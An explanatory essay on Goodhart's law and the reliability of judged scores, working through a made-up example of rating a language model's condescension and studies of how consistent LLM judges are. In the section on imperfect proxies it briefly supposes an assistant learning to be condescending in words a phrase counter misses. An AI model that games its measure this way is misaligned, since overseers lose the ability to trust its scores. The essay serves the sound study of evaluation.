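# Goodhart's law and noisy judges: how measures of a behaviour come apart from the behaviour

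## Targets, proxies and judges

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart first made the observation about monetary policy in 1975, and people now apply it to school tests, police statistics, citation counts and the scores that developers use to train and compare AI systems. The law often obscures a second problem, which is that many measures are poor even before they become targets, because no instrument measures the thing of interest directly. Somebody has to judge the helpfulness of an answer or the quality of an essay, since neither can be read from an instrument the way room temperature can be read from a thermometer.

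The target, written T, is the behaviour or quality that an evaluator wants to know about. A judge is a person, language model or test program that assigns a score to an item, and this judged score, written J, stands in for T. Judged scores take time and money to collect, so evaluators look for a faster or cheaper measure, called a predictor and written P, and check it against J. A proxy is anything that people measure in place of the target, so J and P are both proxies. Evaluators see J and P but not T.

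### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how condescending a language model's replies to the public are. She asks raters to score each reply from 0 to 10. Because raters are slow, she also writes a program that counts stock phrases such as "as I already explained". Let T be how condescending a reply really is, J one rater's score and P the phrase count. The six replies below are invented, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic exact.

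| Reply | Target T | Rater's error | Judged score J | Phrase count P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | +1.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

Variance measures spread. It is the average squared distance of a column's numbers from their mean. Every value of T lies one point from the mean of 5, so its variance is 1. The judged scores, J, lie 0.5, 1 or 2.5 points from their mean, two at each distance, so their variance is the average of 0.25, 1 and 6.25, which is 2.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in the same units as the scores. It is 1 point for T and about 1.58 points for J.

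The variance of J is the variance of the target T plus the variance of one rater's error, or 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The variances add because the error is unrelated to T, so the rater is no more likely to score too high on a condescending reply than on a courteous one. Later uses of the example keep both figures, which describe a fairly noisy rater. Reliability is how much of such a score would repeat on a second scoring.

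Pearson correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate it, we multiply each reply's distance from the mean in one column by its distance from the mean in the other, average these products, and divide by the product of the two standard deviations. For T and J, the products are −0.5, 1, 2.5, 2.5, 1 and −0.5. Their average is 1, and the product of the standard deviations is 1.58, so the correlation is 0.63. The same steps give 0.42 for P and J. Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. If the rater added two points to every score in J, the correlation with T would still be 0.63, but the average level of condescension reported from those scores would be inflated by two points.

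Either link in the chain can break while the other holds. The link from T to J breaks when judges misjudge the target, for instance when a whole panel rates any long reply as condescending. A program that counted words would then match the panel very well, but it would be measuring length. The link from J to P breaks when the judges are right but the predictor doesn't detect what they noticed. For example, a predictor that looks for stock phrases can miss the condescension in a reply that explains to a nurse what a fever is, because the reply may contain no such phrases.

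The evaluator also cannot work out the correlation between T and P from the other two correlations. If she knew only that T and J correlate at 0.63 and that J and P correlate at 0.42, the correlation between T and P could be anywhere from −0.44 to 0.97. The low end would arise if the phrase counter agreed with the rater mainly where the rater was wrong. In the table, the correlation between T and P happens to be 0.67, so the counter is a better measure than its 0.42 correlation with the rater would suggest, because the rater's noise lowers that figure.

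### Where Goodhart's law comes from

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply. They ultimately wanted to control inflation, and a monetary aggregate (a defined total of money in the economy) seemed like an intermediate target they could manage. Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of that, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the very aggregates the banks had chosen.

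This led Goodhart to tell a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to the law. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and he credits others with making it a serious part of the social sciences.

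Goodhart places his law close to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when the policy governing them changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy no longer hold. He thinks his law is somewhat more general because the authorities adapt too. Once they have announced a target, they want to show that they have met it, and they may overlook manipulation that helps them claim success. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, limits the law to real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions of the period when economists collected the data, which excludes patterns that were only ever coincidences. Popular versions leave out this qualification.

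The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. Versions of his law date from 1969, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with noting the problem first and Goodhart with noting it independently. In the version people usually cite, from *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979), Campbell wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the social process it was supposed to monitor.

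Campbell gave specific cases, though he called his evidence mostly anecdotal. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. This made the clearance rate less accurate and the outcomes less just. In Texarkana, a schools experiment paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test.

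The wording that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on the growth of auditing in British universities, which she adapted from a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge. She was writing about examinations, where the more a university expects a certain degree result from its students, the less that result distinguishes one student from another. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, a writer on accountability who had recast Goodhart's remark in similar terms a year earlier. Her "target" is a figure that someone has to reach, whereas the target T in the example is the quality behind the figure.

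The three versions have different implications if the assistant's developers start rewarding low phrase counts. On Goodhart's version, the correlation between phrase counts and condescension found in old replies will tend to collapse. On Strathern's broader version, which mentions neither a statistical relationship nor degrees, the count is no longer a good measure. Campbell's version comes in degrees, and it alone includes harm to the replies themselves. For example, the assistant might drop useful reminders of what it said earlier because they contain a counted phrase. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that writers have since stretched the law well beyond Goodhart's formulation, arguably until its meaning is ambiguous.

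### Imperfect before use, worse after it

Much of that ambiguity comes from merging two claims. The first is that a proxy is imperfect before anyone acts on it. In the table, nobody has tried to influence one rater's scores, but the scores correlate with the target at 0.63 because the rater is noisy. The second claim is that acting on a proxy makes it worse. This requires evidence that the same proxy tracked the target less well after people began to use it than before.

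Campbell's remarks on school tests contain both halves of such a comparison. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators of general school achievement under normal teaching, but lost this value once the scores became the goal of the teaching. Goodhart's evidence also allows a rough comparison, since the aggregates that the banks did not choose went through the same oil shock. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the banks picked the aggregates with the best records, and the best records usually owe something to luck. Some of the later decline in performance would therefore have happened without any pressure from the banks.

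The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More or better raters can reduce an error that was there from the start, but they may do little about an assistant that has learned to be condescending in words the program does not count. The damage also depends on how the proxy is acted on. Picking the best-scoring reply from a batch does a different kind of damage from rewriting replies until they score well.

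### What is wrong with pursuing a proxy

Philosophers disagree about where the harm lies. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) begins with a relative's long holiday in Europe with two friends who wore step counters. The friends would not go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen calls this value capture, in which a simplified, usually numerical version of a person's rich or developing values takes over their reasoning. In a 2021 talk of the same title, he argued that the damage is to autonomy, because people who internalise a metric hand over the work of deciding what they value. He does not object to proxies as such, and sets aside cases in which people choose, monitor and adapt a proxy "under full reflective control".

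In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. Showing that a proxy distorts values is not enough to answer this, because all proxies leave something out by definition, and they can still be worth using when the real thing is too complicated to measure. He answers with a model that the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, the world consists of several features, such as happiness and beauty. More of each is better, but all of them draw on limited resources, and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximising the proxy drives every uncounted feature down to its lowest possible level, because if any were still above that level, one could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a counted feature, which would raise the proxy further.

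Whether maximising a proxy leaves the world worse off depends on where it started. In Neth's example, true value is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy is happiness alone. Maximising happiness ends at about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a clear loss if the world started with 3 units of each, a total of 6, but a small gain if it started with 2 units of each, a total of 4. Neth therefore proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when at least one feature the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Where the condition holds, pursuing the proxy to the end is worse than doing nothing. Neth finds the condition plausible for a world that is already somewhat well-rounded.

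The result concerns only the long run and doesn't indicate how soon the damage arrives. Neth accepts that a proxy can be "locally valid", meaning that increasing it also increases true value near the starting point, and that using one may be fine if nobody optimises too hard. He offers the model as an explanation of why value capture is often bad, but it captures only part of Nguyen's complaint. Someone who grows healthier by following a step counter has had a good outcome but may still have stopped asking what health is for. A program that minimises a phrase count has no values of its own to lose, so only Neth's question about outcomes applies to it.

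Neth takes the term "proxy failure" from John, Caldwell, McCoy and Braganza (2023), who in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* regard it as an inherent risk in any system that pursues goals. Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals’ perverse effects on proxies*, rejects the vocabulary of failure and success altogether. He argues that most goals are abstract and have several meanings, which no single concrete measure could translate. His objection also applies to the condescension example, because the table assigns each reply one true value of T. If one rater takes condescension to mean explaining the obvious and another takes it to mean a superior tone, no single column of true values fits both meanings, and part of the 1.5 that the example counts as error is disagreement about what the evaluator was asking.

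## Reliability: how much of a score would repeat

The evaluator in the example cannot see the rater's errors, so she has to find out how noisy the scores are in some other way. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for mental tests in the early twentieth century, treats each score as the sum of two parts:

J = true score + E

The true score is the average a reply would get if raters like this one scored it independently, over and over. E is private error, which is unrelated to other raters' errors and so averages out. The true score is repeatable but not necessarily correct. If every rater marks long replies as more condescending than they are, that mistake remains in the true score because averaging can't remove it. The six replies have no shared error of this kind, so the true score equals the target T.

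Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. For one rater in the example it is 1/2.5, or 0.40, and the other 60% of the variance is noise.

We can use a second scoring to calculate the variance of the true scores, which we can't observe directly. Suppose a second rater gives the six replies 5.5, 4, 2.5, 4.5, 6 and 7.5. Her scores have the same mean and variance as the first rater's, and her errors are unrelated to his. Multiplying the two raters' distances from the mean gives 0.25, 1, 6.25, −1.25, 1 and −1.25. These products average 1, which is the variance of T, because the true score is all that the two sets of scores have in common. Dividing by 2.5 gives a correlation of 0.40. The correlation between two equally noisy, independent scorings is therefore the reliability of either one. It is lower than the 0.63 between one rater and the target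 because both sets of scores now contain noise. The 0.63 is the square root of 0.40, and it is also the upper limit on how well any predictor can correlate with the rater's scores.

The evaluator can also use reliability to calculate an error bar in points. Multiplying the standard deviation of the scores, 1.58, by the square root of 1 − 0.40 gives 1.22, the standard deviation of the rater's error, which testers call the standard error of measurement. It can be large even when reliability is high. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, describes a benchmark on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The 95% interval around each model's score still extends about 3.2 points either way, so two models closer than that may swap ranks when someone repeats the evaluation.

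### Averaging several raters

If k raters score each reply independently and the evaluator averages their scores, the true score doesn't change and the error variance falls to 1.5/k. Averaging the two raters above gives 5.5, 4, 2.5, 6, 6 and 6. The variance of these averages is 1.75, with 1 from the target and 0.75 from the remaining error, so their reliability is 1/1.75, or 0.57.

The general rule follows from the same step. Write R for the reliability of one rater, so that R is the true share of a single score's variance and 1 − R is the error share. Averaging k raters divides the error share by k, and the new reliability is R / (R + (1 − R)/k). Multiplying top and bottom by k gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

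reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With four raters this comes to 1.6/2.2, or 0.73. Eight raters reach 0.84, and it takes 14 to reach 0.90, so each additional rater raises reliability by less than the one before. The formula also applies to the length of a test. Stanford AIMS Lab calculates that a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 with 100 similar items and 0.94 with 200.

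In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 of GPT-5's solutions to a space-trajectory problem five times each. Reliability was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the average of five, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Both figures come from the same variance estimates, so their agreement with the formula doesn't test it. They also cover only one judge's runs. Averaging those runs reduces the error that varies from run to run, but not any error Gemini makes every time.

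### Repeating the judge, the panel or the question

The reliability of a set of scores depends on what the evaluator repeats. She can ask the same judge again, ask a different judge, or compare a judge's answers to different questions about the same reply.

The first two can give very different figures on the same data. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models each give three scores, on a scale from 0 to 1000, to each of the same 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. This design let him split the variance by source.

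| Source of variance | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 14,552 |
| Some judges mark lower than others overall | 4,048 |
| Judges differ over particular essays or essay topics | 3,716 |
| The same judge changes its score between runs | 1,877 |

If the evaluator reruns the same judge, its overall severity is the same for every essay and doesn't affect how they compare. Its opinions about particular essays repeat along with the real differences between essays. Only the last row is noise, so reliability is 18,268/20,145, or 0.91. That figure is a poor forecast of what happens if she switches to a different model as judge, because the first judge's opinions about particular essays no longer repeat and reliability falls to 14,552/20,145, or 0.72. This is the right figure if she only wants to rank essays. If an essay has to reach a pass mark, differences in severity between judges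 matter as well, and reliability falls to 14,552/24,193, or 0.60.

The third comparison, between questions, is called internal consistency. Suppose the evaluator replaces the 0–10 score with a checklist, on which the rater answers yes or no to items such as "explains something the reader obviously knows" and "uses a superior tone". She can then check whether replies that earn a yes on one item tend to earn it on the others. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, and its version for yes/no items is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20. If K is the number of items and p the share of replies that earn a yes on a given item, then

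KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) over the items / variance of the total scores)

When the items are unrelated, the variance of the total scores equals the sum of p(1 − p), and KR-20 is zero. The more positively the items correlate, the larger that variance becomes and the closer KR-20 gets to 1.

Because internal consistency needs only one pass by one judge, it is quick to measure and easy to misread. The coefficient will rise if a rater dislikes a reply and marks it down on every item, and it will be low even for a perfectly accurate rater if the items concern different things. Fernández-Dols's objection to single measures of abstract goals suggests that explaining the obvious and sounding superior may be two such items.

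### Intraclass correlation, kappa and alpha

For numerical scores, researchers usually report reliability as an intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between the items. Consistency versions ignore differences in judges' overall severity, as Pearson correlation does, while absolute-agreement versions count them as error. The 0.72 and 0.60 from Sunkavalli's essays differ in this way. If the raters in the condescension example also differed in severity, with a variance of 1, the consistency version would stay at 0.40 and the absolute-agreement version would fall to 1/3.5, or 0.29.

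Many judgments are labels rather than scores, and the obvious statistic for labels is the share of items on which two raters agree. When a label is rare, this share can be high even if the raters seldom apply it to the same items. Suppose two raters each flag 50 of 1,000 replies as condescending. They both flag the same 10 replies, each flags another 40 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 910. They agree on 920 replies, or 92%, even though the second rater passed 40 of the 50 replies that the first flagged.

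Two raters who flagged 5% of the replies at random would agree almost as often. Both would flag a reply 0.25% of the time and both would pass it 90.25% of the time, for a total of 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the available room above chance the raters have used:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If each rater had flagged half the replies and they still agreed on 92%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. When two raters flag at the same rate, as these do, kappa equals the Pearson correlation between their labels, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. The 0.16 can therefore be compared with the 0.40 correlation between the two raters who gave scores.

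Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so on a five-point scale a 1 against a 2 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa makes the more distant disagreements count for more. It still handles only two raters at a time, and Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to Cronbach's) removes that limit. Alpha compares the average disagreement between ratings of the same item with the disagreement expected between ratings drawn at random from the whole set:

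alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For labels, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The two raters who flag replies disagree on 8% of them, against 9.5% expected by chance, so alpha is again about 0.16. For scores, disagreement can be the squared difference. The two raters who scored the six replies have an average squared difference of 3, against 5 for random pairs, so alpha without a small-sample correction is 0.40, the same as their correlation. Alpha also works when some raters have skipped some items, so it is common in large annotation projects. Researchers often take 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

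### The same rater on a narrower set of replies

Reliability depends on the items as well as the judge. Suppose the assistant's developers fix its worst habits, and the evaluator collects new replies whose true condescension is 4.5 or 5.5 instead of 4 or 6. The variance of T falls from 1 to 0.25. The rater's error variance is still 1.5, so reliability drops from 0.40 to 0.25/1.75, or 0.14. The evaluator would now need 16 raters to reach the reliability of 0.73 that she previously got with four.

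Psychometricians call this range restriction. The rater is as precise as before, with a standard error of measurement still at 1.22 points, but the replies are more alike, so the same error makes up a larger share of the variance in scores. Conversely, if the evaluator added enough very rude and very courteous replies to raise the variance of T to 6, the same rater's reliability would be 0.80.

Labels also become less reliable when a behaviour becomes rare, even if the raters' error rates stay the same. If two raters each catch 80% of condescending replies and wrongly flag 5% of the others, with independent errors, their kappa is 0.58 when half the replies are condescending and 0.18 when only 2% are.

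In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior – and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), several raters scored a group of language models on a range of behaviours. Reliability was at least 0.80 on every behaviour except safety calibration, where it was 0.60. The paper attributes the low figure to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum, rather than to disagreement among the raters.

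A reliability of 0.14 still means that one rater's scores are a bad guide to which of the new replies is more condescending, whatever the reason. But it doesn't show that the rater is worse than one whose reliability was 0.40 on a different set of replies. Reporting the spread of the scores or the standard error of measurement beside the reliability lets a reader see whether the rater's error or the variation among the replies has changed.

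### One judge under one prompt

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built a set of 210 short answers to 15 science questions, for which he knew the correct verdicts in advance. Each question had a checklist of ten claims that an answer might contain. He put a random subset of the claims into each answer and usually replaced each missing claim with a sentence on the same sub-topic that said something different. For instance, one answer about refrigerators said that evaporation releases heat into the interior. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present. In the refrigerator answer, it correctly marked the claim that this sentence had replaced as absent, but gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned.

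The judge returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the individual verdicts. Nearly all its mistakes were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present. Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from the correct verdicts, which contain no scoring error.

A perfect judge would also have received 0.52, so the figure does not show that about half the variance in this judge's scores was noise. The figure comes from how Zhu built the answers. He chose the claims at random, so the presence of one did little to predict the presence of another. The correct totals have a variance of about 4.67 (a standard deviation of 2.16), compared with about 2.47 if the ten claims were entirely unrelated. Putting these two variances into the KR-20 formula gives 0.52 without using the judge's scores.

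The two coefficients match almost perfectly partly by luck, as Zhu acknowledges. When he added random mistakes to the correct verdicts at the judge's own error rates, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. The judge's actual mistakes clustered in certain answers and questions. Mistakes that recur within an answer look like real differences between answers, so the clustering raised KR-20. Only 13 questions were left after unusable outputs were excluded, too few to rule out a difference of 0.05 between the two coefficients.

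His simulations separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the judge. He held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied how much the answers differed in the share of claims they contained. KR-20 averaged 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of containing any given claim, and 0.68 when that chance ranged from 10% to 90% across answers. The judge's accuracy mattered much less at realistic levels. On the most varied set of answers, raising the error rate from zero to 5% lowered KR-20 by 0.04. KR-20 was almost the same for a judge with a 10% error rate on one set of answers (0.451) and a judge with a 20% error rate on a more varied set (0.457).

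An evaluator can't tell from a single set of scores how much of the variance is error. The first rater's column in the condescension example has a variance of 2.5. That could be 1 from the target and 1.5 from error, but an error-free rater scoring more varied replies could produce the same 2.5, and so could a rater assigning random scores to identical replies. Splitting the column into checklist items does not help, because the judge's errors end up in the apparent differences between replies, between items, or in what is left over, where they mix with variation unrelated to the judge. To separate the two, the evaluator has to change the judge or the prompt while keeping the replies fixed, or obtain gold labels, which are labels from a more expensive and trusted method.

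Rerunning a judge under the same prompt is not enough to establish that its scores are reliable. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, Zhu found that the judge gave identical scores on both runs. This produced a reliability of 1.000, but so would a bad judge that never varied. He proposes rewording the scoring instruction several times and measuring how much the scores change, since anyone who deploys a judge has to commit to one wording. In his simulations, this design detects the effect of wording even for a judge that never varies under a fixed prompt, but three wordings give an imprecise estimate. For one such simulated judge, the estimated reliability averaged 0.87, and individual studies ranged from about 0.67 to 0.99.

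Zhu has not run that study on a real judge, and his data come from a single model doing a task close to sentence matching. His argument about what KR-20 can reveal does not depend on either. He also finds the misreading in published work by Junhyuk Choi and colleagues, who concluded that models with reliability below 0.7 were basically unfit for judging. They did vary the prompt, which gives some information about the judge, but whether a model reaches 0.7 still depends on how much the scored samples differed in quality.

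### How often language-model judges contradict themselves

Repeated runs reveal the part of a judge's error that varies even when the input and settings stay the same. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured it for three open-weight models. Each model judged the same material three times with the same prompt and settings, including a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 it nearly always picks the most likely one.

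On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie, the figures were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. On SummEval, where the judge scores summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were fairly consistent about coherence and factual accuracy but very inconsistent about fluency.

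Newer judges at a temperature of 0 look much steadier. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found an average test–retest reliability of 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on the harder JudgeBench across 16 models, though some of the most repeatable judges strongly favoured answers in a particular position. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), judges at a temperature of 0 agreed with themselves at least 95.5% of the time over five runs. Because these studies used both newer models and a temperature of 0, they cannot show which made the difference. Sunkavalli compared the same judges at temperatures of 0.7 and 0 and found that the higher setting, which is the evaluator's choice, accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge.

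Turning off random sampling makes a judge repeat its verdicts, including the wrong ones, without making it more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared judges' SummaC verdicts with human labels, using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries. Without sampling, Llama 3.1 scored 58.4%, against an average of 59.1% for its single runs with sampling. The DeepSeek model scored 69.3% against 69.8%, and Qwen 3 scored 79.2% against 79.4%. They read this as a loss of performance, but the differences are no larger than the usual variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that turning off sampling did not help. Taking the majority verdict of three sampled runs, which can cancel some of the mistakes that vary between runs, raised the scores slightly, to 61.4%, 72.3% and 80.6%.

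It is harder to say whether these judges are less consistent than people. On SummEval, repeated scores from the same language model agreed more closely than scores from different people did. But a fair comparison would need the same people to score the same items twice, and Haldar and Hockenmaier found no such repeated scores in the existing benchmarks.

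## The ceiling that reliability puts on correlation

When the evaluator checks her phrase counter against a rater, the rater's private error lowers the correlation she sees. A program that reads only the replies cannot predict that the rater will score one of them 1.5 points too high. Even a program that measured exactly how condescending each reply was would therefore correlate at only 0.63 with one rater's scores. This ceiling is the square root of the scores' reliability. It depends on the judges and the items and is the same for every predictor.

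### Deriving the ceiling

Let S be a reply's true score, also called its expected score, so that J = S + E. Let P be any predictor that a program computes from the reply alone. The covariance of two columns is the average product of their deviations from their respective means, and it is the numerator of the Pearson correlation.

1. Because J is a sum, its covariance with P splits in two: cov(P, J) = cov(P, S) + cov(P, E).
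2. The last term is zero. Over repeated scorings of one reply, E averages zero while P stays the same, so their product averages zero too. This leaves cov(P, J) = cov(P, S).
3. Dividing by the standard deviations of P and J turns the left side into a correlation: corr(P, J) = cov(P, S) / (sd(P) × sd(J)).
4. Multiplying top and bottom by sd(S) gives corr(P, J) = corr(P, S) × sd(S) / sd(J).
5. Reliability is the variance of S divided by the variance of J, so sd(S) / sd(J) is its square root.

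The result is

corr(P, J) = corr(P, S) × √reliability

No correlation is larger than 1, so corr(P, J) cannot be larger than √reliability. A predictor reaches this ceiling only if it is an increasing linear function of the expected score. The algebra is the same whether the noise comes from raters or neurons, and the blog post *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* proves the same bound for recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, where a neuron's firing rate varies between showings of the same image.

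The six replies fit the equation exactly because the invented counts are unrelated to the rater's errors. The phrase counter correlates at 0.67 with the target, and 0.67 × 0.63 = 0.42, the correlation that the evaluator sees. In a real sample this small, the counts and errors would be somewhat related by chance, which could push a predictor's correlation above the ceiling.

Averaging ratings from more raters raises the ceiling. The last column of the table shows the correlation the evaluator would observe for a predictor that correlates at 0.70 with the target.

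| Judged scores | Reliability | Ceiling | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Average of 2 raters | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Average of 4 raters | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Average of 14 raters | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The predictor is equally good in every row. The ceiling limits only how much of its quality the evaluator can observe. A predictor can even measure the target better than the judge used to check it. The phrase counter's correlation with the target is 0.67, higher than the rater's 0.63, but an evaluator who saw only the counter's 0.42 correlation with the rater would probably have discarded it.

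### Spearman's correction

The general rule, which allows for noise in both columns, comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman. Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, was looking for a sound way to express how closely two things correspond. Measurement error weakens, or attenuates, a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

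In the example, the two raters' true scores are identical, so the true correlation is 1. Each rater has a reliability of 0.40, so the formula gives an observed correlation of √(0.40 × 0.40), or 0.40. The phrase counter returns the same count every time, so its reliability is 1, and only the rater's noise lowers the correlation between the counter and a rater.

Dividing both sides by the square root gives the correction for attenuation:

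corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

For the phrase counter this is 0.42/0.63, which recovers the 0.67. The predictor may be noisy too, for example if it is a language model that gives a different score on each run. Correcting for the model's noise as well would estimate how well the average of very many runs would do. If the evaluator plans to use a single run, she should correct only for the judge's noise.

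Spearman (1910) reported that the formula "met with much opposition". He defended it by arguing that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends on how efficiently somebody happened to measure the two things. A corrected correlation is still only an estimate. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, passes on the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's warnings that the correction does not improve the measure or its power to predict, and does not replace precise measurement. Muchinsky also thought corrected values unsuitable for significance tests. The correction widens the confidence interval as it raises the estimate. If the evaluator observes 0.44 on 100 replies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.59. Dividing by 0.63 gives a corrected value of 0.70 and an interval from 0.42 to 0.93, even if she knows the reliability exactly.

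Researchers can also use the formula to put a lower bound on the product of the two reliabilities without measuring either. Trafimow (2019), in *Drawing Conclusions about Reliability Without Measuring It*, points out that the true correlation is at most 1, so this product must be at least the square of the observed correlation. If two measures correlate at 0.70, the product is at least 0.49. A researcher who finds a strong correlation can therefore use it to answer a critic who suspects the measures are unreliable, but a weak correlation could reflect either a weak relationship or unreliable measures. In one of Trafimow's examples, an observed correlation of 0.29 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.49 if the reliabilities multiplied to 0.35, so an evaluator needs to know how reliable judged scores are before rejecting a predictor for its low correlation with them.

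### Noisy ratings or a weak predictor

In speech-quality research, the ceiling helps to diagnose a low correlation. Listeners rate clips from 1 to 5, and developers build programs to predict the average rating. *RHO-PERFECT* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling from the individual ratings. For each clip, it divides the variance of the ratings by the number of ratings, which gives the variance of the noise left in that clip's average. It then averages this noise variance over all the clips and subtracts the result from the variance of the clip averages, which leaves the variance of the expected scores. The ceiling is the square root of the variance of the expected scores divided by the variance of the clip averages. The method works even when some clips have more ratings than others or provoke more disagreement. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with three or more ratings each.

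He found no public dataset that people had rated twice, so he tested the estimate by splitting raters into two groups. The square of the ceiling from one group should match the correlation between the groups' averages. The two figures were 0.798 and 0.801 on one speech dataset, and 0.734 and 0.728 on a set of film ratings. The match was looser on another speech dataset, at 0.258 and 0.297. Because both groups came from the same pool of people, the test could not detect any error the whole pool shared.

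Cumlin then tested DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts speech quality, on 2,500 clips with five ratings each. The last column below corrects the observed correlation for the raters' noise by dividing it by the ceiling.

| Clips | Observed correlation | Ceiling | Observed / ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
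| Bursty distortions | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

If the program had come as close to the ceiling on bursty clips as it did overall, its correlation on them would have been about 0.64. Noisier ratings therefore explain roughly half of the drop from 0.873 to 0.392. Better ratings alone would not eliminate the rest.

The remainder could appear even if the program's mistakes are no bigger on these clips. Clean clips presumably differ less in quality than the full set does, and this range restriction lowers correlations for predictors as well as judges, even when their errors stay the same size. Correcting for the judges' noise does not remove this effect on the program, so it is useful to also report the size of its prediction errors in rating points.

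### When the predictor shares the judge's errors

The second step of the proof holds only if the judge's errors are unrelated to the predictor. The simplest way to violate this condition is to test a predictor on the same scores it was trained on. A program that had memorised one rater's scores for the six replies would have a correlation of 1.0 with them. Dividing by 0.63 gives a corrected correlation of 1.58, which is impossible. The program's real correlation with the target is 0.63, the same as the rater's.

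Evaluators can make a similar mistake when they compare a rater with a panel that includes him. The average of the two raters in the example has a ceiling of 0.76, yet the first rater correlates with it at 0.84 because the average includes half of his error. To make the comparison fair, evaluators need to leave his scores out of the average.

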